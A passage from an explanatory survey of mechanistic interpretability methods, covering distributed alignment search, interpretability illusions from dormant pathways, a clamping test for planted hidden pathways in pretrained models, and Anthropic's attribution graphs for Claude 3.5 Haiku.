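| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 77 | 94 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 | 66 | 86 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 58 | 80 |
| The whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 46 | 77 |
| DAS with a simple non-linearity | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 | – | – |
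| DAS with a small neural network | 83 | 70 | 72 | – | 81 | 95 |

Among the baseline methods (the first four rows), DAS did best on every variable here. It also did best in the other models, except on the carry variable in Gemma-2 2B, where selecting neurons scored 33% and DAS scored 31%.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features, which are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. These features scored slightly or substantially lower than plain neurons in all 12 comparisons that Arad and colleagues list. DAS has an advantage over the features because it learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions, while the features are fixed before the search begins. Neurons have no such advantage, since researchers selected both neurons and features with the variable in mind. Rewriting the activation as features therefore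 did not help to isolate these variables.

The last two rows come from the 2025 shared task, in which one team entered two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network, and the other only through tanh, which squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. Both scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher than ordinary DAS on the facts about cities. Gains on multiple choice were smaller, and the tanh version did no better than ordinary DAS on the carry variable.

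Two details make it less likely that these are the kind of gains Sutter and colleagues warned about. The team used the small neural network only while training the map, so it couldn't look up answers during the test. The simpler version also did about as well, so most of the gain did not come from greater flexibility. The non-linearity may just help training find better directions.

But neither detail rules out that the map learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem and ask for more controls. Two obvious controls would be a random network and a set of unfamiliar cities, since the same kinds of test showed that the maps in Alpaca and Pythia were misleading.

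### Sorting inputs by whether the algorithm fits

An accuracy of 0.86 could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most prompts and wrong for the rest. Strict causal abstraction can't distinguish these cases because it either holds or doesn't. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that this makes partial explanations hard to reason about.

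Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which an algorithm fits:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, and find an alignment with a middling score.
2. Take pairs of inputs and swap the variable in both directions. Link the two inputs if the network matches the algorithm both times.
3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
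4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

The last step matters because anyone can raise a score by discarding the failures afterwards. If a classifier can predict the failures on new inputs, the failures follow a real pattern.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. Their initial hypothesis had only one variable, the final answer, and scored about 0.78 at one site. The method split the inputs by whether "A and B" was true, which suggested that the site held only C.

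The observed score of 0.78 is close to the score expected if the site holds only C. In that case, a swap makes the network compute "(A and B) from the base, or C from the source", while the hypothesis predicts the source's whole answer. These differ when C is false in the source and "A and B" has different values in the two inputs. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, that happens with probability 1/2 × (2 × 1/4 × 3/4), or about 0.19, so the expected score is about 0.81.

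Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure. This separated A from B. They concluded that the model computes the formula as written rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". A middling score had therefore helped them improve the hypothesis, although they still had to supply the task and a first hypothesis.

They also studied how Gemma-2 2B answers questions such as "Who filled a cup?" when given a list of ten people and what each one did. They hypothesized that the model looks up the person by position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The hypothesis worked for the first three positions and the last one, but failed for the six in between. Other researchers had already found this pattern by examining each position, which made this case a useful check on the method. A classifier that used the model's internal features picked out new inputs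 on which the hypothesis was 98% accurate.

A high score within a group does not always show that a subspace represents the variable, though. In Llama-3.1 8B, Li and colleagues tested a subspace that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. It scored only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace can pass that test without representing language at all. Swaps between cities with different languages are the informative ones, and most of them failed.

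## Planted pathways: interventions that give the right answer for the wrong reason

An interchange intervention combines activity from two ordinary runs. Ordinary prompts may never produce that combination, so the later layers can receive an off-distribution state. The noise in causal tracing and the replaced inputs that distort circuit scores have the same effect. With those methods, the main worry was that the model would fail for an irrelevant reason. But an off-distribution state can also produce the predicted answer through computation that the model never uses on ordinary text, and a researcher would then count that answer as evidence for the wrong mechanism.

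### A direction that works only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first hidden value carries the input x but can't affect the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second can affect the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*. Only the third passes x on to the output.

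Patching along the direction halfway between the first two values replaces their sum with the sum from the source run but leaves their difference unchanged. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so the two values become 3 and 2.

| Run | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
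| Patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if we had replaced the third value. But the third value is still 1. The patch used information from the disconnected value to switch on the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. MLP block 8 lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The block's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of their activity can't affect anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a single direction in this activity to carry the order of the two names, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much patching lowered the logit difference. A drop of more than 100% means that the model on average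 prefers the wrong name, which was the aim of the patch.

| What they patched | MLP block 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, the disconnected part was defined as whatever the Name Movers' queries can't read, and removing it made little difference.

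They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the block has learned. They expect such directions in any MLP block that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream. They therefore recommend searching the residual stream itself and using other methods to check what a learned direction does.

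Dormant pathways may also explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers that don't store it. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit is supposed to change the model, so using a dormant pathway doesn't make it a bad edit.

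### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called such cases an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how the network's activity is arranged, which a good method should be able to find.

Their main argument uses the same three-value network. The third value is the right one to patch, but part of its direction is also disconnected, because raising the third value by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part, patching what remained had only 20% of the original effect, so this test would classify even the right direction as an illusion.

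That figure depends on how long the patched direction is. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. If we restore its original length, patching it has the full effect. But the misleading direction also has the full effect after the same removal and rescaling, so the test still can't tell the two apart. This happens because the network has one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer can influence that output, and both directions reduce to it. The toy network shows how a dormant pathway can produce the right answer, but it is poorly suited to testing for one.

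The two groups also agree that rotating the network's axes makes the misleading direction look like the natural one. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix activity from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream, which seem to have different functions.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. Patching the direction in MLP block 8 made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, a result they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the 46.7% change large for one component, since three such changes would flip the answer. In a separate factual recall experiment, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this trains the direction to produce one particular answer, and that a proper test would use facts not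 included in the training.

In practice, both groups would reject the MLP direction and accept the one in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues got similar results. Their disagreement matters more if an intervention often succeeds on new prompts but still uses the wrong pathway, because there would be no low score to reveal the problem.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Interventions often produce states that a model doesn't normally reach. Suppose a model's ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates can do this for any convex shape except a box aligned with the axes.

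They then tested three methods in language models: DAS, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and adding the average difference between two groups of activations. All three produced states that diverged from ordinary states more than ordinary states diverge from one another.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* if it doesn't change what later layers compute. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect. A *pernicious* divergence activates a hidden pathway. In one of their small networks, adding the average difference between classes switches an input's classification from B to A, but only by activating a neuron that is inactive on every ordinary input of either class. A divergence that seems harmless on the tested prompts may still change the answer in another context.

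Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. An unusual pathway may be acceptable if researchers only want to show that a direction can control the output, but it is a problem if they want to show how the model normally produces that output.

Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they average ordinary states in which the variables already have the values the swap should produce, and penalise the patched state's distance from that average. On the price-comparison task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone also helped the learned alignment transfer to classes left out of training.

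The penalty discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell them apart. Luo, Feng and colleagues' *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a method with the same limitation. It uses a diffusion model to move altered activations back towards ordinary ones, so that a model's text stays fluent when researchers steer the model.

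### Planting pathways in pretrained models

To test whether they can detect a pernicious intervention, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and the 1.4B and 6.9B versions of Pythia. Their tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

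For each unit they planted, they

1. chose a layer after the intervention site, and a direction in the input to that layer's MLP block at the final token,
2. measured how far every benchmark prompt reached along this direction and set a threshold slightly above the maximum,
3. added a unit whose output is zero below the threshold and rises above it, and
4. connected the unit so that its output could affect the model's answer.

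If ordinary prompts reach at most 4.0 and the threshold is 4.2, the unit stays inactive on all of them. An intervention that reaches 5.2 activates it. Each modified model had 24 such units. Interventions could activate half of them by moving further than ordinary states do along a direction in which those states already vary. They could activate the other half only by moving in directions in which ordinary states hardly vary.

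The pathways came in four versions:

- *Silent*: the new units write directly to the residual stream.
- *Hijack*: they drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- *Distributed*: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range*: they drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen labelled each intervention by comparing the model's answers when the pathways were on and when they were off. Suppose a patch from a "queen" prompt into a "king" prompt makes the model prefer "she" by 2 logits. If the model prefers "he" by 1 logit once the pathways are off, the patch was a *wrong-mechanism success*. If the model still prefers "she", its own computation was enough to produce that answer.

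They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, most of which had planted pathways. The interventions included ordinary patches, average differences at up to five times their normal strength, and directions learned with DAS.

### Distance is a poor warning sign

One check is to measure how far the patched activation is from ordinary activations at the same site. The library *reward-lens*, for example, flags activations beyond a set distance and labels them "pernicious" if the patch also has a large effect.

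Liu and Chen scored such checks only on successful interventions. They used AUROC, the chance that a check gives a higher warning score to a randomly chosen success that worked through the wrong mechanism than to a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect check gives 1.

Distance to the nearest ordinary activation never scored above 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push was often enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own computation required a larger one. This result may partly reflect how sensitive they made the pathways, which they did not vary.

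The distance measure that *reward-lens* uses, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, was inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82. Grant and colleagues had proposed a test that adds the unusual part of a patched state to ordinary states and measures the effect. It was also inconsistent, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87.

### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention:

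1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each answer, record the normal range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and record the answer and its logit difference.
3. Run it again, but clamp every later neuron to its normal range for that answer. Work through the layers in order, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the one before.
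4. Calculate how much of the preference for the answer disappears:

score = (preference before clamping − preference after clamping) / typical preference on ordinary prompts

A negative result counts as 0. If the model typically prefers its answer by 4 logits, and clamping changes a preference of 3 to −2, the score is (3 − (−2))/4 = 1.25. A divergence that has no effect on neurons in later layers scores 0.

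The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two tasks.

| Planted pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Clamping with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The good results in the first three rows are partly due to how Liu and Chen defined the labels, which was by switching units off. A silent unit's normal range is zero, so clamping it is nearly the same as switching it off. Liu and Chen treat these rows as a sanity check.

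The in-range pathways are the harder case. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1, but ordinary prompts activate only one of them at a time. A state with both at 1 is abnormal, but clamping each neuron to its range leaves that state unchanged. In the three larger models, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on such pathways.

The last column shows a variant that first moves each layer's activity towards combinations found in the 30 most similar ordinary runs. It raised the in-range scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models, and to 0.85 for agreement in Qwen. Its pronoun scores were still close to chance in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48), so the test is unreliable for in-range pathways.

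### Trained searches find the pathways

The DAS training objective does not favour the model's own mechanism over another route to the predicted answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, those pathways supplied more than half of the preference in 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task.

For subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but 47–76% in Qwen. DAS used in-range pathways much less often, in 6–25% of its successes on pronouns.

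They also prevented DAS from using either the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which ordinary states varied most. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded in 8–26% of cases, mostly through planted pathways. A researcher who didn't know about the pathways could have concluded that the model stored gender in a second place.

In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers largely solved the problem for unrestricted searches. On the pronoun task, their success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the share of successes that depended mainly on the three easily visible kinds of pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted searches, which succeeded less often but still depended on those pathways in at least 92% of their successes.

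The training objective can also exaggerate effects in unmodified models. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared patching along learned directions with patching the whole state, which involves no training. They proved that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-value network above, replacing the sum of the first two values changes the output by +4, replacing their difference by −4, and replacing the third value by +4. These add up to +4, the effect of a full patch.

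Replacing part of a state can therefore have a larger effect than replacing all of it only if other parts push the other way. An objective that rewards larger effects encourages DAS to select the part that helps and omit the parts that oppose it. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing a single direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire state, instead of maximising the answer's probability, removed most of the excess.

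A learned result that exceeds the whole-state result doesn't prove that a hidden pathway is involved, since almost no computation follows the last state. It is still a reason to report both. In MLP block 8, the whole-state result was −8% and the learned result was 46.7%, which would have been an early warning.

### What happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways. They looked for successful interventions with a score above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than the model's typical preference. For ordinary patches, average differences and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model or task.

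GPT-2 and Pythia hardly relied on abnormal neuron activity, even when DAS had to avoid the main directions. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the direction DAS had first found and the direction of greatest variation. DAS still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably spans several directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

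In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns scored above 1 under the same restriction. All of them came from interventions at the final token after layer 20, where ordinary patches produced no such cases. These interventions drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't switch off a natural pathway to check, and clamping may itself cause later components to compensate.

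The low rates elsewhere are weaker evidence against wrong-mechanism successes than they seem. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff identified 80–94% of these successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when the pathway operated within that range. Liu and Chen also intervened only in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer false successes than inside MLP blocks. Liu and Chen's test clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess effects of learned directions inside a network arise mostly through attention.

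## Claude 3.5 Haiku: attribution graphs in a production model

In the earlier cases, researchers had to choose in advance what to look for, such as a contrast between two prompts or an algorithm to test. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that starts from a single prompt and maps the steps leading to the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The units in these maps are features that a second network learns, rather than attention heads or neurons.

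### Why heads and neurons may be poor units

An attention head or MLP block takes part in many unrelated computations, so its role in one kind of sentence is a poor guide to its role elsewhere. Neurons are smaller, but many also respond to unrelated inputs, which researchers call being *polysemantic*.

The standard explanation is *superposition*. A model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each concept its own combination of neuron activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, gives an example with five concepts and two neurons.

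Suppose the five concepts are directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When only "dog" is active, the activity measures 1 along the "dog" direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two, so the largest value identifies the concept. But if "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", and "dog" and "heart" are both active, the activity measures 0.62 along "apple" and only 0.19 along each of the two active concepts. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at the same time.

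### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. Given an activation x, it computes a long list of feature activations f and then rebuilds x from them:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Here g is a function that sets negative values to zero, W_enc is a learned matrix, the b terms are learned offsets, and each d is the fixed direction of one feature. Training penalises reconstruction errors and feature activity, so only a few features are active on any input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

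In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues used these features to build what they called *sparse feature circuits*. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature affected subject-verb agreement, and added a node for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Sparse autoencoders describe a model's state at one point, but not the computation that produced it. The neurons in an MLP block between two such points respond non-linearly, so one feature's effect on another depends on what else is active. A *transcoder* avoids this problem by learning to predict an MLP block's output from its input. It can then replace the block, and one feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness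 and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues developed their method on an 18-layer research model as well as Haiku. It has six steps.

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

   features at layer k = JumpReLU(W_enc × residual stream at layer k)

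   predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) × features at layer k

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

2. Build the *replacement model* by using the predicted MLP outputs instead of the real ones. Attention works as before.

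3. Build a *local replacement model* for the prompt of interest. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the prediction. Also fix the attention patterns and the model's rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run. The local model now reproduces the original outputs exactly, but only because the error terms fill every gap.

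4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. These contributions are the edges of the *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest outputs.

5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

6. Group similar features by hand into *supernodes*, label them, and test the resulting account by intervening in the original model.

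The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = sum over ℓ of dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ(ℓ) is the vector it adds at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the direction that the target reads. J(ℓ) describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry the vector from one place to the other. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads.

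For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 2. If another feature contributes 1 and an error term contributes −0.5, the total input to the "Texas" feature is 2.5, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold. The edges into a feature always add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, through paths of any length, is

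B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning an attribution graph normally keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This removes roughly nine in ten nodes, but the graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

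The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups then activated features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by setting each group's activation to a negative multiple of its normal value, or by replacing the group with one from another prompt.

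| Intervention | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals | The model handles the whole question as one memorised unit |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes | Identifying the state depends on being asked for its capital |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Haiku gives an answer that isn't a capital | These features have no effect on the kind of answer |
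| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" | The state features are a by-product that can't affect the answer |

The "California" features came from the same question asked about Oakland. The prompt still contained "Dallas" when they were swapped in, so the new answer shows that changing the intermediate step can change the result. It doesn't show how much Haiku normally relies on the two-step route, because boosting the California features strongly enough might override a memorised answer. Features for places other than US states sometimes had to be boosted more. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

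These interventions can also create off-distribution states, so the dormant pathways described in the previous section remain a possible source of error. They are a less likely explanation for the main result, because the "Texas" features in the graph were active on the unaltered prompt.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

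The graph instead pointed to the newline between the two lines. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit", before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers then intervened on these features.

At the newline, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features while adding one for "green" made "green" a likely final word. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect, which rules out a general push towards "green" that would work anywhere in the poem.

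The features for the planned word affected the words before it as well as the choice of the last word. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", and suppressing them made Haiku choose a different transition that suited "habit". When the researchers let Haiku rewrite the whole line after an intervention, it changed the sentence structure to reach the new ending.

To test whether this held beyond one poem, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 other poems. Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, after the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the lines they list as a success ends with "hare" instead of "rabbit".

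The 70% figure measures how often Haiku wrote towards a word that the researchers had supplied. It is less certain how often Haiku chooses an ending in advance on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether Haiku had no plan in the others or the transcoder lacked the features needed to detect one.

### How closely the graphs match the model

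Most of the published validation figures do not come from Haiku.

| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model predicts the same next token as the original | 50% | 18-layer model |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 18-layer model, one example graph |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 18-layer model, the same graph |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects on features | 0.72 | Not stated (20 prompts) |
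| Similarity of direction between predicted and actual changes, one layer after an intervention | About 0.8 | 18-layer model |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 11.5% | 18-layer model |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 21.7% | Haiku |

The 50% figure comes from a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The figure is for the replacement model without error terms. Adding the error terms makes agreement 100% by construction, so that agreement provides no evidence about the mechanism.

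The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms. In the same example, ordinary transcoders for each layer scored almost as well on completeness (0.78) but much worse on replacement (0.37).

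The researchers removed each feature and compared the resulting changes in later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which shows that the graph put the effects in roughly the right order, but not that it predicted their sizes accurately.

Some agreement between the graph and these experiments is also automatic, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer and keep the attention patterns fixed. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B within those layers, inhibiting A must affect B as the edge predicts. The informative results are the effects after those layers, especially on the model's output.

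Those effects are also the ones the local replacement model predicts worst. Its errors compound over layers, and the predicted changes can be badly wrong in size while their directions are still related to the real ones. Larger transcoders made this problem somewhat worse. The successful case studies are less demanding tests, since they usually change several features at once, check only the direction of the effect, and use the range of layers where the effect is strongest.

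Haiku answers 36 + 59 by estimating the total and separately working out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, it answered 98 instead of 95, which is consistent with it keeping the rough total but adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. The same reasoning predicts 92 when they suppress the features for the 9 in 59, but Haiku answered 91, so that prediction was roughly correct but not exact.

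Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the case studies as selected successes. For a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led Haiku to refuse. Features can also be too specific. Twelve prompts led Haiku to write "during", but no feature was active on all of them. Grouping and interpreting features takes people a few hours even for a short prompt, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's announcement of the work.

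Other researchers can now test the method on models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, describes independent implementations that cover Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

### Matching the output by a different mechanism

Accurate reconstruction does not prove that a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the original model, a property called *mechanistic faithfulness*. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a toy model and compares it to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same list.

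The preference for sparse features can cause a mismatch, as a smaller, invented example shows. Suppose a network has three inputs between 0 and 1 and copies each one to its own output. In the training data, usually only one input is above zero, but (1, 1, 1) is also common. A faithful transcoder would use one feature per input, so all three would be active on (1, 1, 1).

Another transcoder can reproduce the training data with fewer active features. It has the feature max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃) for the first output and corresponding features for the other two. A fourth feature, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), represents the common combination and adds to all three outputs.

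| Input | Original network | Sparser transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0), ordinary | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1), ordinary | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1), after an intervention | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 1), after an intervention | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) |

The sparser transcoder makes no errors on ordinary inputs and needs only one active feature for (1, 1, 1). But it has memorised this combination, whereas the network performs three separate computations, and its predictions fail when an intervention changes one input. More training on the same data would not fix this mismatch. Interventions can reveal it, so the compounding errors in the 18-layer model are a more serious concern than the reconstruction error alone.

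Cross-layer transcoders may be especially prone to leaving out steps, because an early feature can write directly to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers.

Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar effect when their 18-layer model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". Ordinary transcoders showed a path through seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph was easier to read because its paths were shorter, averaging 2.3 in length compared with 3.7. But it did not show that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other, which was visible with ordinary transcoders.

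Because of this tendency, a graph that shows only one step is weak evidence that the model takes only one. The Dallas result is less affected, because its graph shows an intermediate step despite the bias towards removing such steps.

### Adding attention to the graph

A graph that fixes the attention patterns can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that features for the first "Sally" promoted the same name at the end, which a reader could guess from the prompt.

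Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method four months later. If we write the information at the query and key positions as sums of features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

attention score = sum over i and j of qᵢᵀ W_QK kⱼ + bias and error terms

where qᵢ is the contribution of one feature at the query position, kⱼ is the contribution of one at the key position, and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the head. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to that position. A second calculation divides each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it.

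To make that division manageable, Kamath and colleagues replaced cross-layer transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Information passes through at most one attention head between neighbouring layers, but it can travel between distant layers through an enormous number of different sequences of heads. The disadvantage is that the steps through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

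In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at the first "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names. They changed only the information that determines where the heads attend, so losing the name itself can't explain the result. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they held the other heads' attention fixed, a difference that self-repair would explain.

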